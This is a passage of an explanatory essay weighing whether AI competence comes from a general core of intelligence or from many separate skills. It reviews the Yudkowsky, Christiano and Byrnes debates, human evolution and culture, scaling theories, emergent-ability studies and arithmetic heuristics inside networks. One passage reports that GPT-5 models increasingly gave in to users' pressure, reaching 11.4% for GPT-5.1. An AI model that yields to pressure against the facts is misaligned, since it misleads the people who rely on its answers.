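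Prunty and colleagues found that AI systems "differed more across cognitive dimensions than across model families". Performance depended more on which ability was tested than on which company made the model, so the systems seem to have had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. This fits poorly with a simple version of the piecemeal view. If every company were adding skills from its own list, the profiles should differ more.

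A common cause other than a general core could explain the similarity. The companies train on much of the same text, use similar methods, and all find it easiest to improve performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. Very few of the test questions required a high level of any ability, and none required the highest, so the systems might differ more on very demanding work.

The researchers also asked 410 employees in six kinds of job which abilities their work required, and found that different workplace activities needed much the same core of abilities. This finding is about jobs, and AI systems need not have the same core. But a large gain in one widely needed ability, such as memory, could make an AI better at many jobs at around the same time. Observers might find this hard to distinguish from the arrival of general competence.

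### Could a general core look jagged?

The obvious reply to the argument from jaggedness is that a core can only use the information it receives. The models that failed to count crossings may have reasoned well from a poor internal description of the picture. Someone with excellent judgment but very bad eyesight would make the same mistake. Poor perception may also explain Gemini's trouble with the mouse, although its failure to identify its own clicking as a possible cause looks more like poor judgment.

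Uneven training could have the same effect. If a core developed mainly through practice on code and mathematics, it might be strongest there, and the reward process described above would widen the gap. Someone who believes in a core could therefore accept every example of jaggedness and expect the weak areas to improve as developers provide better vision, more context and more varied practice. Jaggedness is strong evidence only against the extreme claim that a core alone would make a system good at everything it tried.

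The argument would be stronger if the unevenness persisted after developers had fixed the inputs. Suppose an agent had a complete written record of a research project, good tools and plenty of time, and still kept working on ideas that any experienced researcher would have dropped. Poor vision and missing documents couldn't explain that. Complaints about agents' research judgment suggest something similar, but agents rarely have everything an experienced researcher knows, and they have had much less practice at choosing research directions than at repairing code.

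People are uneven too. A brilliant lawyer may be unable to cook, yet many who believe in a core think people have one. Part of AI's apparent jaggedness also comes from using people as the standard. Compared with a pocket calculator, a person who recognises thousands of faces but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers is very jagged. But Prunty and colleagues point out that an employer can usually assume any adult applicant has the basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate, and can concentrate on what each one has learned. AI systems can have expert knowledge but lack a basic ability, so the same assumption isn't safe for them.

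Some gains in AI have also been broad. The programmer Willison (2026) thought two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many much harder coding problems became solvable at once. The models had improved only incrementally. Developers had concentrated their training on coding, so several separate skills may have become good enough at about the same time. But someone who expects a general core would have predicted much the same thing.

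## The opposing view: a core that makes competence general

A general core could produce jagged skills, so jaggedness doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support it either. People who believe in a core argue mostly from humans, whose ancestors made stone tools and who later built spacecraft. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it might reveal about future AI. They think the same reasoning works in many sciences, that a fairly compact way of learning can produce it, and that partial versions achieve little until the parts work together. If they are right about all of this, an integration threshold is likely.

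### One kind of reasoning for many sciences

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the idea in a series of online chats in 2021. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". They design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other. He also compared different tasks to driving red cars and blue cars. Training a system to drive red cars very well would also make it able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems and manipulating people also have a lot in common, though this is much harder to see, and that people who can't see it will overestimate how easily an AI could master one without the other.

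Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably wouldn't need explicit training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. On this view, an AI would become good at the sciences together. If each science needed its own collection of tools, an AI might instead spend years as a superb biochemist while remaining useless at aerospace engineering.

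Soares also argues that very different kinds of training might lead to the same core, because nearly any difficult task rewards accurate beliefs and sensible plans. A system trained on any of these tasks therefore learns some of the same lessons about how to think. Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well" because systems tend to move towards it from many starting points.

The sciences could arrive together in this sense even if the AI knew little about some of them. Byrnes imagines asking a superintelligent AI about cryptocurrency when its training had included nothing about it. The AI might not know the answer, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert. This partly answers Drexler's point that even a perfect learner would at first know nothing about contract law. If learning a profession takes a day, the delay between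 being able to learn it and being competent at it hardly matters, though the delay would matter more in sciences where experiments take months.

### A compact way of learning

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His test for general intelligence is whether an AI could write a business plan, start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He says that if people were like current AI systems, they could do parts of this work, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

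Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts out random and repeats the same basic unit about 100 million times. The design of the whole brain must also fit in the human genome. Yet people with essentially this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person can also get better at steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without needing a new brain design.

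Byrnes says economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new industry. Many AI researchers think AI systems will take over this adaptation. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because copies of one general design will work out each job for themselves.

This leads Byrnes to some extreme forecasts. He guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could learn everything from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. Once the new approach did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent, compared with millions in AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on language models. That transition might take two years at most, and could even happen within a single training run. In 2025 he thought the new approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

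The genome sets only a loose limit on how complex the brain's design can be, though. It has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. If 1% of that described how the brain learns, it would equal a few thousand pages of text, enough for many separate tricks. So the brain's design could be compact compared with an adult's knowledge and still be piecemeal.

A simple design wouldn't guarantee a jump either. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. The group would find the one-algorithm argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence was simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its research suggests.

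Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to valuable ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. People have tried and failed to prove it for a very long time, but Byrnes doesn't think the proof must therefore be complicated, because many elegant proofs were hard to find. The cortex may likewise work on principles that are simple in hindsight, although decades of failed attempts to explain it would also be expected if it worked through a mass of details.

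### Why partial versions might achieve little

Someone could accept that a core exists and still expect people to find it gradually, first finding weaker versions that are already very useful. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this. Christiano started from the premise that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much.

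Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. He suggested, only as an illustration, that the last insight might be a capacity for reflection. Chimpanzees already have perception, a store of concepts, and memories of events and of how to do things, and adding some reflection might produce a human. The last part could be small, like a missing gear, but Yudkowsky expects it to improve performance across many fields.

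His favourite physical comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a reaction that begins with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations. Raising that average by only 0.2%, to 1.001, results in about 22 billion. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (If Anyone Builds It) uses the same comparison to explain why steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can do isn't necessarily reassuring.

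Yudkowsky also gave examples from business. He said that no earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker than the chain reaction because customers of a shop or a currency tend to go where other customers already are. A rival that is nearly as good may get almost no business, so its low value doesn't show that its technology hardly works.

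The LessWrong essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any computer program given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and very simple machines can have it. But a Turing-complete machine can still be far too slow to be useful. Christiano made a similar point about AI. He thought people could already have built a system that would teach itself to reach any level of ability given enough time, but that nobody had bothered because it would be extremely slow.

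Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect weak early versions. Language models imitate human writing, so they acquire a lot of human knowledge easily and become useful early. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to build up its own understanding, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero started from nothing. Byrnes thinks anything that might stop such an AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from matching language models at useful work, so most of the difficult research would be done before anyone noticed it.

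In a reply to the essay, one commenter argued that people would get useful results earlier by combining an incomplete version with language models or by giving it far more computing power. The commenter predicted that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a huge cluster of chips to train a system that could automate much of AI research. The commenter also estimated that AlphaZero's method would need perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play, a modest gap that would still take time and money to cross.

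Byrnes's scenario requires an approach that stays unimpressive at any scale until it is nearly finished. If extra computing power can instead make up for missing ideas, developers will find weak but working versions first, because they already have the computers. Such an approach is possible, but the fact that it doesn't need to imitate anything isn't enough to show that it would stay unimpressive until then.

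### A coordination layer as the missing part

Some people who think something is missing would still keep language models. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that these models already supply most of the necessary patterns but lack something to control how they use them. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and Chang thinks language models provide only the fast kind, even when they write out long chains of reasoning.

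The proposed layer has four levels. It would bind the model's patterns to the task, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, record earlier commitments, and decide when to assert something, revise it or refuse to answer. As evidence that better models aren't enough, Chang reports that the GPT-5 series gave in to users' pressure more often as the models became more capable, with the rate reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1.

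Chang also claims that the right context produces sharp transitions. In one experiment, language models saw two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every leading model that Chang tested then changed its answer to 8 − 3 from 5 to 11. Chang explains this with a score for each rule the model might follow:

S = ρ − d − γ log k

Here ρ is how strongly the examples support the rule, d is how unstable the model's representation of it is, k is the number of examples and γ is the penalty for using more of them. The model follows the rule with the highest score. Suppose ordinary subtraction scores 0.4, d is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If one example gives the new rule a support of 0.5, the rule scores 0.2 and the model still subtracts. If a second example raises the support to 0.9, the rule scores about 0.53 and the model adds.

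The model could already add and subtract, and the examples changed only which operation it used, so the sudden switch isn't a jump in competence. To support an integration threshold, Chang would have to show that the full coordination layer suddenly improved performance at many unrelated tasks. The design also looks fairly piecemeal, since developers could build the four levels separately and each might be useful before the others were ready.

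### Humans and chimpanzees

The strongest evidence for a threshold is that human ancestors may have crossed something like one. They separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees around six or seven million years ago, which isn't long in evolutionary terms. In Yudkowsky's rough figures, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Some human abilities, such as building spaceships, are missing in chimpanzees entirely rather than present in a weaker form.

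Natural selection spreads small genetic changes, and none of these can have spread because it helped people build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small addition to an ape's brain can open up a huge number of new fields at once. Engineers might find a similar addition for AI, whether or not they were looking for it.

Soares compares people with other animals on flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. With machines, people have far exceeded every other species on all three. A graph of the best performance by any animal would have turned sharply upwards when people started to build aircraft.

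However, there is only one such case, and humans developed larger brains, language, better ways of learning from each other and longer childhoods at about the same time. What the case implies about AI depends on which of these changes mattered.

### Bigger brains, a new ability or culture

The simplest explanation for the breadth of human competence is brain size, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. According to *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a summary by buwilliams of an interview, the researcher Carl Shulman emphasises this difference. He compares the resources that evolution put into larger brains and longer learning with the computing power that companies put into AI. If this is right, humans got their breadth from more of the same ingredients and needed no new mechanism.

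AI Impacts accepts that greater size could still bring disproportionate gains but doubts that this would produce a jump in AI. If more hardware brings large gains cheaply, developers will already be using a lot of it long before their systems reach human level. Early humans, by contrast, couldn't develop larger brains quickly, because they had to find extra food to support them and survive the birth of babies with larger heads.

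Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the explanation that humans gained a new general ability, or improved an old one until it applied much more widely. Of the possible explanations, this one would most directly support an integration threshold. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can yet identify the ability in the brain.

According to the third explanation, the main difference is culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual people owe most of their abilities to knowledge that earlier generations built up. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Like the local Aboriginal people, the explorers ate a fern called nardoo, but they apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely, and their general intelligence didn't make up for that. They grew weaker although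 they were eating plenty of it, and Burke and Wills died.

Henrich thinks culture and biology reinforced each other. As useful knowledge accumulated, people who were good at learning from others had more surviving children. Their descendants could then preserve more knowledge and add to it. Brains matter in this account, but much of what evolved is the ability to learn skills that others have already worked out.

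The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that even some basic tools of human thought, including imitation and the understanding of other people's minds, are mostly products of culture, as reading is. She thinks genes provide a starting kit, which includes greater interest in other people and more powerful general learning, and children use it to develop these tools with help from the people around them. This is closer to the piecemeal view than Henrich's account is, but a believer in a core could accept some of it too, because the starting kit includes general learning.

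### What children and apes can do

The best-known direct comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as copying another person's solution to a problem or working out what that person was trying to do.

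In the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. In the social tests, the children got about 74% right, while the two ape species got between 33% and 36%. If children had been more intelligent in every way, they should have been well ahead in both. The results suggest that humans have a particular advantage in learning from and communicating with others, and that it appears early.

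Other researchers doubted that the comparison was fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children dealt with a member of their own species and had a parent with them, whereas the apes dealt with a human. In *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2017), David Leavens and colleagues added that the children had grown up for two years around people who pointed at things and talked to them, and most of the apes had not. These objections apply mainly to the social tests, so they might shrink the gap there without giving the children an advantage in the physical ones.

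Another problem is that most of the apes were much older than the children, and two-year-olds are nowhere near the limits of human reasoning. An adult engineer understands physical causes far better than any chimpanzee, partly because of education, but perhaps also because some general abilities develop later in childhood. So the study counts against a large general advantage that is present from infancy, but leaves open whether one appears by adulthood. Learning from others is also, in a sense, a general ability, since it can help with almost any skill.

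### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano has a different reply to the argument from human evolution. He says chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them to be good at it, and an ability can change quickly when nothing is optimizing for it. AI companies try very hard to make their products useful, so he expects usefulness to grow much more smoothly. AI Impacts infers that if evolution had selected for the things humans now excel at, there might have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse at those things.

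Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI might develop differently, and that Christiano had assumed smooth progress wherever evidence was missing. The human case shows that some small design changes produce very wide abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Such changes may also be available to AI developers. Yudkowsky accepted that deliberate selection for generality should change the curve of progress, and he thought AI would probably become general with a simpler "brain" than a chimpanzee's. But he saw no reason why it would then take years to become dangerous.

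Both arguments have some force, because they are about different things. Yudkowsky has good evidence that broad abilities can depend on small changes. Christiano has good reason to think that developers would find such changes early, while their systems were still weak in other ways. He told Yudkowsky that a discontinuity depends on whether people build the first version before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and that so far they had built it somewhat before that point.

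Christiano and Yudkowsky never found much common ground on how to measure this. In another conversation, about what would happen as AI approached the critical level, Christiano wanted to track how long AI took to do particular tasks and how good the results were. Yudkowsky thought the main thing people knew was that at a high enough level, "things go whooosh humans-from-hominids style".

### A threshold in culture

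Culture may explain why humans pulled ahead so abruptly, even if no single insight or mechanism made them intelligent. Suppose that each generation invents one new skill and passes on a share *r* of the skills it has. The number of skills eventually settles at

1 / (1 − *r*)

If people pass on half their skills, they end up with two skills. If they pass on 90%, they end up with ten, and at 99%, a hundred. The last group is no more inventive than the first, only better at teaching and copying. The number rises steeply because the formula divides by a number close to zero, as in the model of firms with very well-coordinated workers.

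With *r* at 99%, it would take about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to get within 1% of the limit. People living through the change would hardly notice it, but on an evolutionary timescale it would look almost instantaneous. Actual growth could be faster, because old skills help people invent new ones. So the human case can be evidence for a jump without being evidence for a secret sauce. Humans could have gained slightly better memory, imitation and speech one at a time, until together these made copying reliable enough for knowledge to accumulate.

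Ngo makes a similar argument in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Cultural accumulation is very sensitive to how accurately people pass things on, and chimpanzees evolved with almost no culture to learn from, so there was little selection pressure on them to apply intelligence to technology. AI developers, however, train their systems on human language and knowledge from the beginning. AI systems therefore already have the large gain that humans got from culture, and later systems can't get it again.

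AI may have a related threshold ahead of it, though. Language models learn from human culture but add little to it through their own experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A model that could keep learning on the job, and pass what it learned to millions of copies, would accumulate something like a culture of its own. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that models can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people, and that it would have to come from additional software that kept collecting data and retraining the model.

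Developers have already built weak substitutes, such as the written skills and persistent memory that Anthropic has given Claude. These might improve step by step until AI systems retain most of what they learn. The threshold, if there is one, would then be compatible with the piecemeal view, because AI could reach it through many separate improvements in memory and training.

### The core and the language models of 2026

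Language models are considerable evidence that similar methods work in many fields. The same model can now write software, work on open mathematical problems, and run a shop, though not always at a profit. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that even GPT-3, with its fairly simple design, had generalised more than he had argued it would in his debate with Hanson. But he also attributed GPT-3's breadth to a huge number of memorised "shallow patterns". If he is right, breadth is weak evidence for a core, because broad training can produce breadth without a core.

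They also support the idea that a compact method can produce broad competence. The commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, though getting there took years of research. But while the method can be described briefly, it needs enormous amounts of text and computing power, and Byrnes expects the core to need very little of either.

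The claim that partial versions achieve little has held up much less well. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's first model for writing code. Christiano thought it was not yet useful, but predicted that a series of slightly better coding assistants would greatly speed up programming well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. That is roughly what happened. AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from systems that lack the core by Byrnes's standard. When Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed GPT-3 again, Yudkowsky accepted that its abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

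Byrnes can reply that his forecast is about a different kind of AI. The usefulness of unfinished language models doesn't show that an unfinished imitation of the brain would be useful. This is fair, but it makes his forecast hard to test until somebody finds the new approach. His claims about language models are easier to test, and the results so far are mixed. No AI has built a billion-dollar company by itself, and Andon Labs' agents have struggled to sell anything. But Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids in the same category as search engines, and OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, which is well beyond what a search engine does.

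In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used another of Byrnes's arguments to explain why AI wasn't yet more valuable to most businesses. Skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and Patel argued that if AI systems were really like skilled people, companies would quickly find work for them too. This was a reply to the common explanation that companies need time to adopt a new technology. The comparison suggests that AI still lacked something important at the end of 2025. It doesn't show whether this was one thing or many, because an immigrant brings memory, judgement, social understanding and years of practice all at once.

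Yudkowsky's own expectations are also hard to score. In 2021 he suspected that larger size alone would not make GPT-6 a true AGI. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it used a good deal of reinforcement learning as well as larger models, and people still disagree about what counts as AGI. He also said that a shallow system might be able to prove a major mathematical conjecture through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search, so AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't contradict him or give him much support.

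There could still be a threshold ahead even though today's models are already useful. Yudkowsky observed that early humans couldn't write code or do precise arithmetic when they first began to think generally, whereas an AI that acquired a core would have such skills from the start. If developers added the missing core to a system that already knew most of what people have written down, that system might advance much faster than early humans did.

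## How many separate skills can produce both smooth curves and sudden jumps

An integration threshold would be hard to recognise from a graph of AI progress, because separate skills can produce both smooth curves and sudden jumps. A system that learns thousands of separate skills, each quite suddenly, can improve smoothly overall. Steady improvement in ten skills can make a task that needs all ten seem to become possible suddenly.

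### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its average error is called the loss. As models grow, the loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. Yet individual abilities often seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for both patterns. They suppose that prediction depends on a very long list of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks learn more of them.

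The shape of the curve depends on how quickly usefulness declines. Suppose that the chance of a prediction needing skill number k is proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive number. Once a network has learned the first n skills, its avoidable loss comes only from predictions that need a later one. Adding up the chances from skill n + 1 onwards gives a total roughly proportional to

n^(−α)

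which is a power law. With α = 1, about 61% of predictions need the first skill, 15% need the second and 0.6% need the tenth. A network with the first ten skills leaves about 5.8% of the need unmet, and one with the first hundred leaves about 0.6%. Each skill arrives all at once, but the hundredth affects only about one prediction in 16,000, so nobody would notice its arrival on the overall curve.

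Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros included an odd number of ones, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The network's error on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but its average error across the puzzles fell smoothly. So the mechanism can work, at least on data designed to suit it.

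The evidence from real language was weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of skills should then fall with an exponent of about 1.08. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions and grouped those that would change the network in similar ways if it trained on them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which the researchers considered compatible with the theory because their method was uncertain by at least 0.2. This is a loose test, since a loss exponent of 0.24 would mean that ten times as many skills remove 42% of the avoidable loss, while an exponent of 0.083 would mean they remove only 17%.

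Most of Pythia's individual predictions also improved at several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that each would improve only once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on many skills. That may be true, but if a sharp curve means one skill and a gradual curve means many, the theory can fit almost any curve. They called discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and accepted that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also treated skills as independent, so that only frequency determined the order in which models learned them.

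Researchers still use the theory as a working assumption. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can perform more kinds of computation learns more from the same training budget. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain the limits of training repeatedly on the same text, since repetition adds no examples of rare skills that are missing from the text.

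### Skills that build on other skills

Evidence for hidden jumps has grown since 2023. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. They found frequent breakthroughs in both arithmetic and English that the smooth average loss did not show.

The assumption that skills are independent has less support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with longer training. The paper suggests other models, including one that compares skills to dominoes, where learning one skill starts the learning of the next.

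Liu, Sun and colleagues looked directly for skills that depend on other skills in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They then tested copies of language models saved at different points in training. The models came from four families and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

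The order in which models learned the tasks was similar across families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (identical orders would give 1). In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task after its parts or at the same time. The other 22 cases were exceptions, and ties are likely among the 54 because the saved copies are about 20 billion tokens apart. The agreement also weakened considerably when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score. Still, a common order is hard to explain if every model simply collects unrelated skills from its own training data.

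Liu and colleagues could also predict how a model would learn a composite task from other tasks that it represented similarly internally. For every model, these predictions became less accurate when Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, and combining skills may itself be a fairly general skill.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the original theory's idea that each skill is learned suddenly, but let one skill make another easier to learn. In their account, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often it comes up. Suppose skill A comes up in 4% of examples and has a difficulty of 10, while skill B comes up in 10% and has a difficulty of 50. Learning A takes 250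 units of time and learning B without A takes 500, so the network learns A first even though it is rarer. If knowing A reduces B's difficulty to 5, B then takes only 50 more units.

In one experiment with 64 separate puzzles, the drop in the average error was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical puzzle. In another, 32 tasks each combined a part of their own with a part that other tasks shared. On one of these tasks, the network's error fell partway and levelled off, then collapsed when the network learned the shared part. If a network lacks only the same shared part for many tasks, it could finish learning them all at about the same time. On a graph, this would look very much like an integration threshold, even if the shared part were small and did nothing by itself. Minniti and colleagues have tested their theory only on artificial puzzles and on a small network that turns numerals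 into English words, and they say it may not extend to complex skills that develop gradually.

### A task that needs ten skills

Overall performance can rise smoothly even if each skill is acquired suddenly, and it can jump even if each skill improves smoothly. Suppose that handling a refund takes ten steps, each needing a different skill, and that any mistake ruins the job. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the job succeeds with probability p^10.

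| Success at each step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 99%, an increase of less than a quarter, it completes the whole job about eight times as often. The shop's owner, who sees only finished refunds, may conclude that the agent has suddenly understood the business. Anyone tracking the separate steps would have expected the change.

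The steps in a job can improve at different times. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps but only 20% of the time at the tenth, it completes about 18% of jobs. Raising the tenth to 99% brings the total to about 90%. The tenth step is the missing gear from earlier in the debate, and it is similar to what economists call a weak link, which limits an economy's output.

The success rate on the whole job depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds 90% of the time. If all ten fail on the same jobs, perhaps because some customers write incomprehensible messages, the agent completes 90% of jobs. If no two steps ever fail on the same job, it completes none. The same ten scores can therefore produce any success rate from 0% to 90% on the whole job. When failures overlap completely, the success rate on the whole job matches the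 rate on each step, and there is no jump.

Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 35% of ten-step jobs. If it learned to catch and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step would rise to 99% and it would complete about 90% of those jobs, without any change in its ten original skills. The improvement would also help with many other long tasks, so it might look as if a general core had arrived. Hanson could call error correction one more tool, but it would be an unusually general one.

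### Jumps that depend on the measure

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same arithmetic to question reports that language models suddenly gain abilities as they grow. If an answer has L symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L. The symbols aren't really independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the formula roughly matched the reported jumps.

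For example, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to acquire the ability to add four-digit numbers abruptly at a certain size. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly. Small tests had also made the jump look sharper, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only when the model's top choice among several options is right.

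Later studies found jumps that a change of measure doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), models began to improve on two large multiple-choice exams only after their loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, even though that probability can rise gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to jumps that remain in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

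*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists with a different measure, different questions and different wording, and whether a mechanism inside the network changed too. These checks help explain where a jump came from, but they don't determine whether it matters. For example, a customer can't use a refund with four of its five digits right, so an all-or-nothing score may be the best measure of whether people can use a model, even if it poorly reflects what is happening inside.

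### Combinations of skills

A model's abilities can also grow enormously while its loss falls smoothly. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that understanding a passage of text requires a few skills drawn at random, that simple questions can test this understanding, and that the loss follows the known power law. With the figures they use, increasing both parameters and training data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable loss.

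Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. If you join the passages in pairs, up to 20% of the pairs will contain a mistake. If making the model and its training data ten times larger reduces the error rate to 5% of passages, at most 10% of pairs will contain a mistake, which was the original rate for single passages. Arora and Goyal use this step to prove that whatever their theory guaranteed for single skills before the increase holds for pairs of skills after it. After another tenfold increase, it holds for groups of four.

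With 10,000 skills, there are about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion groups of four. Arora and Goyal point out that training text can't include every combination, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways it didn't see in training. The number of things it can do grows very quickly as its loss gradually falls.

This seems to support the piecemeal view, because new abilities come from old skills. But the theory doesn't explain how a model combines those skills, and a general mechanism might be responsible. The theory also assumes, unrealistically, that skills are drawn at random. In real text, tax law appears with accounting much more often than with poetry, so a model could do well on the average combination and badly on an unusual one. Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that combining skills can be a bottleneck even for a model that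 has the individual skills.

### Narrow rules and shared mechanisms

Since curves reveal so little, some researchers look for the separate parts inside networks. Arithmetic is a good place to start because one method, adding or subtracting column by column, works for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models did simple arithmetic using many narrow rules rather than a general method of this kind.

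In Llama3-8B, one neuron (a single unit in the network) responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, including 226 − 68, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule could find the answer, but a few together could come close. In a simplified version, the range leaves 31 possible answers to 226 − 68, adding a rule for even results leaves 16, and adding a rule for results that end in 8 leaves only 158, 168 and 178.

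To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers replaced each one's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these to a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The rules had built up gradually during training.

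Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and it closely resembles Hanson's picture of many small tools. But the researchers chose which types of rule to look for. The models they studied are also old by now, had to answer without writing out any steps, and treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work column by column. Only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so addition, subtraction, multiplication and division shared many neurons.

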